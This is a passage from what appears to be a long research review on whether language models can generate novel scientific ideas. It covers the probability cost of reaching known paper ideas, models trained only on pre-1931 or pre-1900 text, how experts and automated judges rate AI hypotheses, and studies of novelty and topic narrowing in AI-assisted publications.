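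For a paper at the median, 69.9 bits corresponds to a minimum probability of 2^(−69.9), or about 9 × 10⁻²². The ensemble's 55.8 bits corresponds to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, or one success in 60 million billion attempts. The difference of 14.1 bits makes the ensemble's minimum about 18,000 times higher.

These probabilities don't depend on exact wording, unlike the perplexity of abstracts. For GLM 5.3, reproducing a paper's summary word for word took a median of 1,147 bits, about eleven times as many as reaching the idea.

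The judge accepted fairly loose matches as the same idea. SkillNet, one of the papers used to develop the test, describes a shared library of skills for AI agents, with a map of how the skills relate. Claude Fable 5 found the right research field after 11.9 bits and reached the idea of a reusable skill library after 32.8. At 62.0 bits it learned that the library needed a "skill ontology". The judge accepted its proposal at 64.1 bits, even though the proposal left out the paper's method of creating skills from software repositories.

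Claude Opus 5 used most of its bits to find the right concept. On the 74 papers where it succeeded, it used an average of 72.2 bits, 43.7 of them on questions about missing keywords. Those 43.7 included 19.8 bits for cases where none of its suggested phrases was right and it had to guess a term's first two letters. The model's first guesses therefore often lacked a paper's main ingredient, as we would expect if premise 2 is true. But the model may have used some of these bits to find the authors' preferred name for something it had already described.

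The true chance of having the idea could be much higher than the minimum, for several reasons:

- The calculation counts only the path that the guide chose. Other questions and answers can lead to the same idea, and their probabilities add up.
- The guide is a language model that sometimes picks a poor answer, and a better one would find cheaper paths.
- The first questions have fixed answers with equal probabilities. Opus 5 paid 15.1 bits on average to identify the field and the type of contribution, even if it would have favoured that field when left alone.

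The theorem gives no maximum, so no result of this kind could show that a model is unable to have an idea. A tiny chance of reaching one particular idea also doesn't mean a tiny chance of reaching a good one. A given bridge hand comes up once in 635 billion deals, but players often get good hands. How often models have good ideas depends on how many good ideas there are and how much total probability the models assign to them, and Wen and colleagues don't measure either. They also don't include a human baseline, and a scientist asked to guess the main idea of a paper due out next summer might need 70 bits too.

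GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share the same pretraining and differ only in post-training. On the 40 development papers, with a looser judge that required only the right research direction, the median number of bits needed to reach a paper's idea fell from 100.6 for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3. Post-training can narrow a model's output, but here more of it made later ideas easier to reach, or at least taught the model to ask better questions. The number of bits the ensemble needed didn't rise significantly for papers published later in the test period, so four more months of progress in the field didn't make new ideas noticeably harder to reach.

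The technical report on Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, was the only paper that none of the five models reached. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the many new techniques it combines. Of the papers that the ensemble did reach, two of the three hardest were also technical reports. These reports may be hard to reach because a model must guess many separate things, each of which adds to the difficulty, rather than because their combinations are unusual.

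### Models trained only on old text

The papers in these tests are too recent for anyone to know which are breakthroughs. Many older breakthroughs are known, but modern models have been trained on text about them. Telling a model to act as if its training had ended earlier doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that later knowledge still affects the model's answers, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. The alternative is to train a new model only on text from before the breakthrough.

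Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?") that Hassabis thinks this would be a test for artificial general intelligence.

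Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. He gave it experimental results that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, as well as Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. For the photoelectric effect, the model once proposed that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the idea, and most of its other answers imitated the language of old physics without explaining anything.

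Even the good answer is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one version of Hla's model, which was first trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Hla then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to make it reason about why 19th-century physics fails to explain the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the radiation from hot objects. Physicists in 1900 didn't know which of their many unsolved puzzles would overturn the theory, but a model trained this way is given those puzzles to work on.

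The largest of these models in the first half of 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they suggest testing such models on inventions that came soon after the cutoff, including Sikorsky's helicopter, photocopying and Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but their first results are more modest. They gave talkie a few example Python programs and asked for new ones, and it managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that talkie could use the idea of an inverse, but the task was far simpler than the inventions they propose as tests.

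Levine and colleagues also found that text from after 1930 had leaked into the training data. Old books can carry modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Their filter missed some of this text, so talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If such a model described a helicopter or a computer, its developers would have to prove that its training data didn't mention one.

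Text from after a model's cutoff date can leak into its training data, and the leak can be hard to detect if the model is weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is evidence against one only if the model can answer similar questions about events before the cutoff. Many of these models know too little to do that. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the two versions of talkie scored 20.3 and 22.6, while the modern models Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 scored 98.2 and 94.4.

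### Zahavy's argument that models can't make Einstein's leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models would fail Hassabis's test for a more basic reason than lack of training data. In *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from known rules, induction finds a general rule in many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. His argument is:

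1. Induction could not have led to general relativity, because there was almost no error for it to correct. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations extremely well. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers explained it by supposing that there was an undiscovered planet, Vulcan.
2. Deduction could not have led to it either. It works out the consequences of a theory's basic assumptions, and Einstein had to find those assumptions first.
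3. Einstein found them by abduction, using physical imagination. He pictured a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. This is now called the equivalence principle.
4. Language models have only text and no experience of falling, so they can't take this step. Zahavy suggests that interactive simulations of the physical world could eventually supply what they lack.

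He concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions. It might also have avoided a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann nearly had the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations contradicted Newton's in weak gravity.

The first step in Zahavy's argument is historically accurate, but it shows less about language models than he suggests. A program that only fits theories to measurements would have gained little by replacing Newton's theory of gravity. But a language model doesn't have to make the discovery during training, because someone can ask it afterwards to look for conflicts between accepted theories. Zahavy himself thinks a model could find the conflict that troubled Einstein, between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the new physics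 of electromagnetic fields.

The fourth step has the least support. Zahavy relies on Einstein's recollection that words played no part in his thinking, but there may be other ways to make the same discovery. Books describe falling and standing in lifts, and a model can reason from those descriptions without having felt anything. Zahavy reports no experiments of his own on this point. In the most relevant experiment in Zhang Jiaxin's article, Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the systems but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each one. This supports the claim that fitting data doesn't automatically reveal the law behind it, but a model trained on orbits is very different from one trained on physics texts.

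Zahavy's account also shows a flaw in Hassabis's test. Einstein had the thought about falling in 1907 and published the equivalence principle that year, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 would already have it. The remaining work was mostly the part that Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do. Testing whether a model could reach the principle itself would require a cutoff of 1906. Hla's test has the same flaw, because he gave the model the elevator thought experiment.

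General relativity's most striking combination joined gravity to the geometry of curved spaces, a branch of mathematics that Einstein had to learn from Grossmann. Zahavy counts the search for the right mathematics as deduction, which he thinks models can do. But he thinks a model could not have taken Einstein's step of connecting falling with weightlessness, two closely related subjects. If he is right, models lack the ability to see a familiar fact differently, and pushing them to combine more distant subjects wouldn't give them that ability.

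The historical models' failures don't show whether Zahavy is right, because models this weak would probably fail either way. They are weak partly because of the quality of old text. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or about 70% after simple cleaning. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The models behind the discoveries of 2026 are far stronger.

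More post-training could make up some of the difference, but it tends to bring in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this made some of its behaviour anachronistic. They hope to use historical models as graders in future. Without that or a similar safeguard, a model capable of discovering relativity might have learned too much from modern models for the discovery to count.

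## How scientists and automated judges rate the ideas models propose

An unusual combination that would lead to a breakthrough helps only if a person or a program recognises it among the thousands of other ideas a model proposes. Gwern hopes that generating ideas in bulk could work, but this depends on judging ideas being easier than inventing them. Judging research ideas is also hard, both for experts and for the programs that laboratories now use in their place.

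### More novel on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large blind comparison between a model's research ideas and those of experts. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one proposal each, on one of seven topics, within ten days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the model ranked these to pick the best. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10.

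The model's ideas had higher average scores than the researchers' ideas for novelty (5.64 compared with 4.84) and excitement (5.19 compared with 4.55). They scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The researchers probably didn't submit their best work. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in only the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers often disagreed with one another. When half of them sorted the best quarter of ideas from the worst, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their overall scores rose with their scores for novelty and excitement but had almost no relation to their scores for feasibility.

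### The advantage disappeared after the experiments

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The team assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the method itself. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

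| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas finished lower on each, but with only 43 projects, those final differences are not significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

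Much of the drop in scores came from evidence that the first reviewers didn't have. Several of them had assumed that a proposal's experiments would succeed, while the later reviewers could see the results. Six AI ideas had also called for large human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusion.

The fall in novelty is harder to explain this way, because testing a method doesn't make it less original. Stricter reviewers can't fully explain it either, since the human ideas kept their novelty scores. Some of the original advantage probably came from how the proposals read on paper. However, all the ideas were about prompting language models, and the size of the drop may be out of date because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models.

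### What scientists said they would pursue

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists about puzzles from their own papers. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the central puzzle and its background from each preprint, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed their own hypotheses.

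Each participating scientist received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They rated each one from 1 to 9 on how novel it was, how feasible it was, how likely it was to be true and how willing they were to pursue it. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and they didn't rate any human ones for comparison.

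The scientists cared most about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true. Comparing hypotheses rated by the same person, Bao and colleagues estimated

change in willingness ≈ 0.31 × change in probability + 0.13 × change in feasibility + 0.12 × change in novelty

Novelty made a hypothesis more attractive, but less than half as much as probability did. A hypothesis that seemed one point less likely to be true had to seem about 2.6 points more novel to be equally attractive.

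The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even after the analysis accounted for the three ratings. They considered such hypotheses more probable and feasible, but less novel. They had usually just tested their own hypothesis and may have had good evidence for it, so this preference may not be a bias towards the familiar.

Differences between fields were small. Social scientists gave the models' hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Medical researchers were the most willing to pursue the hypotheses, about 8% more than social scientists. Bao and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings in social science may reflect the field's many competing theories, which leave a model with no standard answer to reproduce. Social scientists also gave probability somewhat less weight than biologists and medical researchers did.

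Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses than less-cited scientists, although they rated them no lower. Across all fields, willingness was 0.16 points lower at the top of a field's citation ranking than at the bottom. This difference was mostly in social science. When the analysis allowed it to vary by field, it was 0.51 points in social science and 0.06 to 0.12 points elsewhere.

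### Hypotheses that predict no effect

The models almost never predicted that an expected effect would not occur. In one preprint, for example, scientists proposed that changing the mix of political views in people's social media feeds for six months would not affect their hostility towards the other party. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, both predicted that it would. Scientists proposed such null hypotheses in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists proposed one, none of the 26 models did.

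This matters because a breakthrough that replaces a dominant idea can start by showing that an accepted effect doesn't exist. It somewhat supports Li and colleagues' suspicion that models seldom challenge what a field believes. But the prompt asked for "publishable" hypotheses, and journals prefer positive results, so some models may have avoided null hypotheses for that reason. The human rate may also be too high, since scientists sometimes present a disappointing result as if they had predicted it.

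Post-training doesn't consistently cause the shortage of null hypotheses. The tuned version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer than its base model, and the tuned Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer, but the tuned OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

### Reasoning models and variety

Bao and colleagues also compared 19 ordinary chat models with seven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They represented each hypothesis as a point in a space of meanings and measured how widely each model's hypotheses spread out from the puzzles. The reasoning models' hypotheses spread out more than the chat models' and about as much as the scientists' own. In a repeat with 10,000 journal articles from 2026, the spread was 0.896 for the reasoning models and 0.695 for the chat models.

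Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since switching on thinking mode pushed both of their models further towards bridging and synthesis. There are several possible reasons:

- **They measured different kinds of variety.** Chen and colleagues sorted ideas by the type of argument, while Bao and colleagues measured distance in meaning. Proposals to join two literatures on cancer and two on climate would be far apart in meaning but have the same label.
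- **They gave the models different tasks.** The survey's models started from a puzzle instead of a list of papers, and a puzzle invites an explanation more than a combination.
- **Only Chen and colleagues compared a model with itself.** The survey's two groups differed in more than reasoning. Five of the seven reasoning models came from OpenAI, two of the seven could search the web, and the chat models included several very small ones.

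Comparisons within a single model are better evidence of what thinking does, though they cover only two models. Applying both measures to the same ideas would show whether the results conflict. If they don't, thinking may help a model find more varied subjects but not more varied ways of approaching them.

### How well automated judges agree with experts

Developers often ask language models to score ideas because experts are slow and expensive. Si and colleagues (2024) found that the best model judge agreed with expert reviewers about which ideas were good or bad 53.3% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. The same judge had picked the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions 71.4% of the time, so its success with finished papers didn't carry over to proposals.

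The three judges in the survey did little better, with ratings that never had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists'. They gave nearly everything a fairly high score, while the scientists were often harsh. They also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human reviewers in 2024 had the same preference, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

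Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, test this more directly, using research questions from computer science papers. Automated judges preferred the models' questions to the papers' questions, while experts preferred the papers'. The automated comparison gave the models an advantage, because it compared the best of five generated questions with a single human one. But the experts also found many of the generated questions too narrow or too close to one source, problems that the automated judges often missed unless the prompt asked about them.

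Newer judges also have difficulty with the extremes. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the novelty of ideas from 1 to 5. The ideas came from *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), a collection of 1,381 that experts had already rated. Most of the models' scores were 3 or 4, and five of the six models never correctly identified an idea in the top category. Yet the models' written reasons covered most of the experts' points. A simple classifier, trained on the internal activity of open models at the end of their reasoning, rated ideas more accurately than those models did, though it was still often wrong. Some of the error therefore arises when a model turns its reasoning into a score.

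Small changes to a judge's prompt can also change its ratings. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked judges which of two ideas was novel. Removing a sentence about what human reviewers had decided changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, created versions of ideas that were emptier, logically flawed or more richly detailed. Judges gave the stronger of two versions a higher score only 50.4% of the time. They did so 75.9% of the time when they first received a description of the writing style and a warning not to reward it.

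*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favourable result. An automated judge's novelty scores typically differed from experts' scores by 1.70 points, while the experts' scores differed from one another by 1.73. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge can get a small gap by giving every idea the average score. If experts' ratings follow a bell curve and correlate with one another at less than 0.5, such a judge will be closer to a typical expert than another expert would be.

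*InsightPro* (2026) avoids this problem by using correlations, and its results are the best sign that automated judges are improving. Three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, including novelty. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.57 among the experts, and stronger models' scores matched the experts' more closely. However, the ideas came from several systems, so some of this agreement may come from telling good systems from bad ones, which is easier than picking the best idea out of thousands from a single system.

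### Training a judge on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues used their survey to train a judge of their own, based on the open model Qwen3-14B. It gives each hypothesis a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict which of two hypotheses a scientist rated higher:

P(scientist prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

For example, if A scores 0.8 higher than B, the predicted chance that the scientist prefers A is 69%. Training also accounts for the gap between the scientist's two ratings.

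On new pairs of hypotheses, a version trained for biology matched the scientist's judgment of which was more novel 69% of the time, and one trained for social science did so 64% of the time. Untrained judges matched it 53% to 61% of the time when they compared two hypotheses directly, but only 30% to 43% when they scored each one separately, probably because they often gave both the same score and ties counted as errors.

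Bao and colleagues point out that their trained judge exceeded the 61% agreement they found between reviewers at academic conferences. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers were judging finished papers and the trained judge was predicting ratings of short hypotheses. The gain over untrained judges is more informative and shows that scientists' views on novelty are partly predictable. A judge trained on those views will also learn to undervalue whatever scientists currently undervalue.

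### How selection removes unusual combinations

The survey's figures allow a rough estimate of how strong this filter is. Suppose an unusual combination seems two points more novel than an ordinary idea and two points less likely to be true. Scientists' willingness to pursue it would fall by 2 × 0.31 points for seeming less likely to be true and rise by 2 × 0.12 for novelty, a net drop of 0.38 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. If a tenth of 1,000 ideas are unusual in this way, scores follow a bell curve, and the top ten are shortlisted, unusual ideas would make up about 6% of the shortlist on average instead of 10%. With a penalty of a full standard deviation, they would make up 0.5%, and most shortlists would contain none, even if the unusual ideas were as good as the others.

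Automated judges can underrate an unusual combination of ideas by treating it as no more than its parts. Sternlicht and colleagues describe a judge that at first agreed with human reviewers that an idea joining two concepts was novel. After it was given papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". The same could happen to almost any unusual combination, because each part usually has its own literature. However, the researchers found this case by looking for errors, and on average, giving judges related papers made little difference or helped slightly.

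Models propose many routine combinations, and a more lenient judge would accept too many of them. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed a warning against trivial novelty from the prompt, every judge became worse at comparing human ideas with generated ones. But a strict judge may also reject the rare good combination.

A judge that gives nearly every idea a middling score doesn't penalise unusual combinations, but it can't distinguish an exceptional one from the rest, so ideas are selected by chance or for their writing style. Testing the ideas avoids both this problem and the penalty for unusual combinations, because the result of an experiment or a proof check doesn't depend on how familiar an idea looks. But unless every idea can be tested, someone still has to choose which ones to test.

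## What happened to the novelty of published papers once researchers used AI

In most laboratories, people still decide which ideas to test and publish, so published papers reflect both what AI suggests and what scientists accept. Papers that use AI as a research method tend to cite more unusual combinations of sources, but together they cover fewer topics than other papers. The evidence on AI as a writing aid is less consistent.

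A biologist who trains a neural network to classify cells uses AI as a method, while one who asks ChatGPT to redraft an introduction uses it as a writing aid. Researchers detect AI methods from mentions in titles and abstracts, and AI writing from the wording. Neither approach can show whether a model suggested the idea for a paper, so these studies are only indirect evidence on premise 2.

### Papers that used AI as a method

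*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* compares 697,551 papers from 2004 to 2024 that used AI with 430,165 that didn't. The team searched for AI keywords, used a language model to remove false matches, and sorted the remaining papers by whether they applied an existing AI model, adapted one to their problem, or developed new AI methods. A paper counted as having atypical sources if it ranked in the top 10% of its field for citing journals that rarely appear together. It counted as having a new phrase if its title or abstract contained a noun phrase that no earlier paper had used and at least one later paper reused.

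The adjusted differences in the table are percentage-point differences between each group and papers that didn't use AI, after accounting for year, field, number of authors and similar factors.

| Use of AI | Atypical sources | Adjusted difference | New phrase | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Any | 21.8% | +16.1 | 20.6% | +5.0 |
| Applied an existing model | 27.0% | +19.1 | 17.9% | +2.3 |
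| Adapted a model | 17.0% | +12.0 | 23.4% | +10.2 |
| Developed AI methods | 15.2% | +10.3 | 23.4% | +7.3 |

The large difference in atypical sources may be mostly mechanical, as the team acknowledges, because anyone who applies a computer vision program to cell biology has to cite work on both, whether or not the idea is good. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) found a similar pattern in a collection of 227 million works. They used a language model to separate studies that used AI from those that only discussed it, based on their abstracts. The studies that used AI cited more computer science than other research did, but not more work from other outside fields. So using AI methods seems to add one new kind of source to a paper without leading researchers to read more widely.

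New phrases are better evidence of new concepts than unusual reference lists are, and AI papers have a much smaller advantage on this measure. Before adjustment, they were slightly less likely than other papers to introduce a new phrase. Adjustment reverses this, perhaps partly because AI papers are more recent, so other authors have had less time to reuse their phrases. Scientists who applied a ready-made model had the most unusual reference lists but introduced the fewest new phrases. Those who adapted a model to their problem introduced more.

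### Less ground covered together

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined how wide a range of subjects papers that used AI cover as a group. They trained a language model to identify these papers by title and abstract among 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. It identified 310,957, or 0.75%. A second model represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together.

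Hao and colleagues then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field and calculated each group's "knowledge extent":

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the centre of the group. This is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated the draw 1,000 times, and the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The AI papers were also less evenly spread.

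Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Selection probably explains some of this gap, since scientists who publish more papers have more chances to publish one that uses AI.

The comparison doesn't show that AI has narrowed science, though people often read it that way. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than all other papers combined. And if fewer than 1% of papers are narrower than the rest, science as a whole has hardly narrowed. Most of the papers that used AI also predate ChatGPT and used older techniques, so they are weak evidence about language models.

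Detection errors could also matter because AI papers are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.25% of ordinary papers, about a third of the AI group would be misclassified. Random errors would make a real difference look smaller, so the true gap could be larger than 4.63%.

Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data best explained where scientists adopted AI. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to adoption. This suggests that the narrowing could reverse where AI supplies the missing data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied one such case, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug development has not yet shown a similar increase.

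### How each paper can be more novel while a field narrows

Suppose ten medical papers each study a different disease, and two of them use a method that researchers rarely apply to that disease. A novelty index based on references would count 20% of the papers as novel.

A few years later, ten new papers all use an image-recognition model. Six apply it to lung cancer, two to melanoma and two to diabetic eye disease, because large collections of images exist for these diseases. If medical papers still seldom cite work on image recognition, all ten count as novel on the index. But they cover only three diseases, down from ten, and the normalized entropy over the original ten diseases has fallen from 1 to 0.41.

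Both results are correct, because the index compares each paper with the wider literature, while entropy compares the ten papers with one another. The same difference probably explains how the two large studies of AI methods can both be right. When hundreds of scientists bring the same standard AI model into a new field and apply it to the same kind of data, each makes an atypical combination, but their papers resemble one another.

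Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing a given AI paper covered 3.46% more ground on average than those citing other papers, but cited one another 22% less often. Scientists seem to take an AI result in many directions while building less on each other's work, and some end up doing nearly the same research without knowing it.

### Papers that AI helped to write

In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) studied about two million full-text papers from 2021 to 2024, mostly biomedical. They estimated the share of each paper's text that resembled AI writing and compared papers by the same author in the same field across years, which controls for lasting differences between scientists.

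They used a simplified disruption index, (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ), which leaves out later papers that cite a paper's sources but not the paper itself. They measured the breadth of a paper's sources by the entropy of its references across 26 fields. The table shows how much each measure would change if a paper's share of AI-like text rose from 0 to 1, based on citations from the first 18 months.

| Year of publication | Disruption | Breadth of sources |
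|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −0.165 | 1.277 |
| 2022 | −0.002 | 1.225 |
| 2023 | 0.274 | 0.739 |
| 2024 | 0.335 | 0.455 |

From 2023, an author's papers with more AI-like text were also more disruptive than the author's other papers. They still cited a broader range of fields, but the link between AI-like text and breadth was much weaker than before. Yan and Ni suggest that AI may help scientists make new combinations from sources close to their own field.

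The evidence for this is fairly weak. A third of the rise in disruption came between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected many papers. The effect is also small in practice. Yan and Ni compared papers by the same author and found that going from no AI-like text to all AI-like text raised disruption by 0.151. The average share of such text in this literature rose from 0.05 in 2021 to 0.19 in 2025, which would raise disruption by only about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

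A more serious problem is that the AI detector's scores changed in meaning. In 2021 almost nobody used a language model to write papers, so a high score mostly reflected an author's style or subject. By 2024 it partly reflected real AI use. This change may explain why the link between high scores and broad sources weakened, even if scientists' reading habits stayed the same.

A change in citing habits could also raise the disruption index without any idea displacing another. If a paper's sources are obscure, later authors are less likely to cite them alongside it, which raises its disruption score. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 2.1 million preprints to compare researchers before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI writing. Afterwards, these researchers posted 23.7% to 89.3% more papers than similar researchers,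 depending on their field and background. They were also 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references were about four months newer and slightly less cited.

The shift towards lesser-known sources is surprising, because models asked to fill in missing citations tend to suggest famous papers. But Kusumegi and colleagues found the same shift using a method that doesn't depend on detecting AI writing. They compared people who reached arXiv, a large preprint library, through Microsoft's Bing or through Google, before and after Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023. After the change, Bing users opened 26.3% more books, relative to Google users, and chose newer and less-cited papers. People who choose from an AI search tool's results may therefore read a wider range of sources than models cite on their own.

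A paper can cite a wider range of topics without containing broader ideas. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, examined 69,209 health informatics papers. Those with signs of AI writing cited more references from a wider range of topics, but their titles and abstracts were closer to the centre of their own topics. A novelty index based on references would rate them as more novel, while one based on text would probably rate them as more typical. AI might have made the wording more conventional, or suggested extra references that had little to do with the argument.

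### Repetition and missing null results

Two studies looked for changes in whole fields over time, without comparing papers that used AI with papers that didn't.

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) measured how much of a paper repeats recent work in different words. They took 300 papers a year from each of eight fields between 2015 and 2025, and compared each with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. Without that fixed number, a growing literature would offer more chances to find a match. Two passages matched if they were very close in meaning and shared at least six specific terms, but had no author in common and no identical run of five words.

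The share of text that matched another paper averaged 0.432% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.343% in 2025. It roughly doubled in a second database. A language model judged that 139 pairs of matched passages from 2025 made essentially the same scientific claim, compared with about 26 pairs a year before 2021. Only about 5% of the matched pairs of papers had a citation between them.

Even in 2025, nearly 99% of the text had no match, although comparing it with more papers would have found more matches. Matches began increasing in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have started the trend. Doron-Arad and Mossel think language models may have accelerated it, but they leave the cause open. A paper that repeats a claim in one passage can still be original as a whole.

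Bao and colleagues, whose survey found that models rarely propose null hypotheses, looked for a similar pattern in 38.9 million papers on medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that reported an absence of effect, relationship or difference had been rising, perhaps because reforms encouraged scientists to publish negative results. After ChatGPT's release, it fell sharply in both fields, and more so in medicine, where AI research is more common.

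To check whether AI editing removes null statements, Bao and colleagues had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing their content. The share of abstracts with such statements stayed the same. The test is limited because the abstracts came from arXiv, which has few medical papers. It also didn't cover drafting, when a model may choose which results to mention.

They also measured how spread out each field was, using the average distance of its papers from the centre. Medicine expanded briefly after 2022 and then contracted. Three years is a short period for such a trend, and it is hard to link the change to AI with only two fields.

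### Where the findings conflict

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found little sign that research topics had narrowed in general. They measured the average difference in vocabulary between pairs of papers, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Topics stayed about equally diverse in physics and mathematics. Computer science became less diverse, but the decline began years before ChatGPT and continued at a nearly constant rate. The health and life sciences seemed to narrow faster after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases from sections such as licensing and author contributions.

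Stock phrases can't explain the other two results as easily. Bao and colleagues used abstracts, which rarely contain such phrases, and Doron-Arad and Mossel removed licensing text and ignored the beginnings and ends of papers. The studies of repetition and vocabulary may both be right, because two random papers have so little in common that a rise in repeated text from 0.4% to 1.3% would barely change the average difference between them. It is less clear whether medicine has narrowed.

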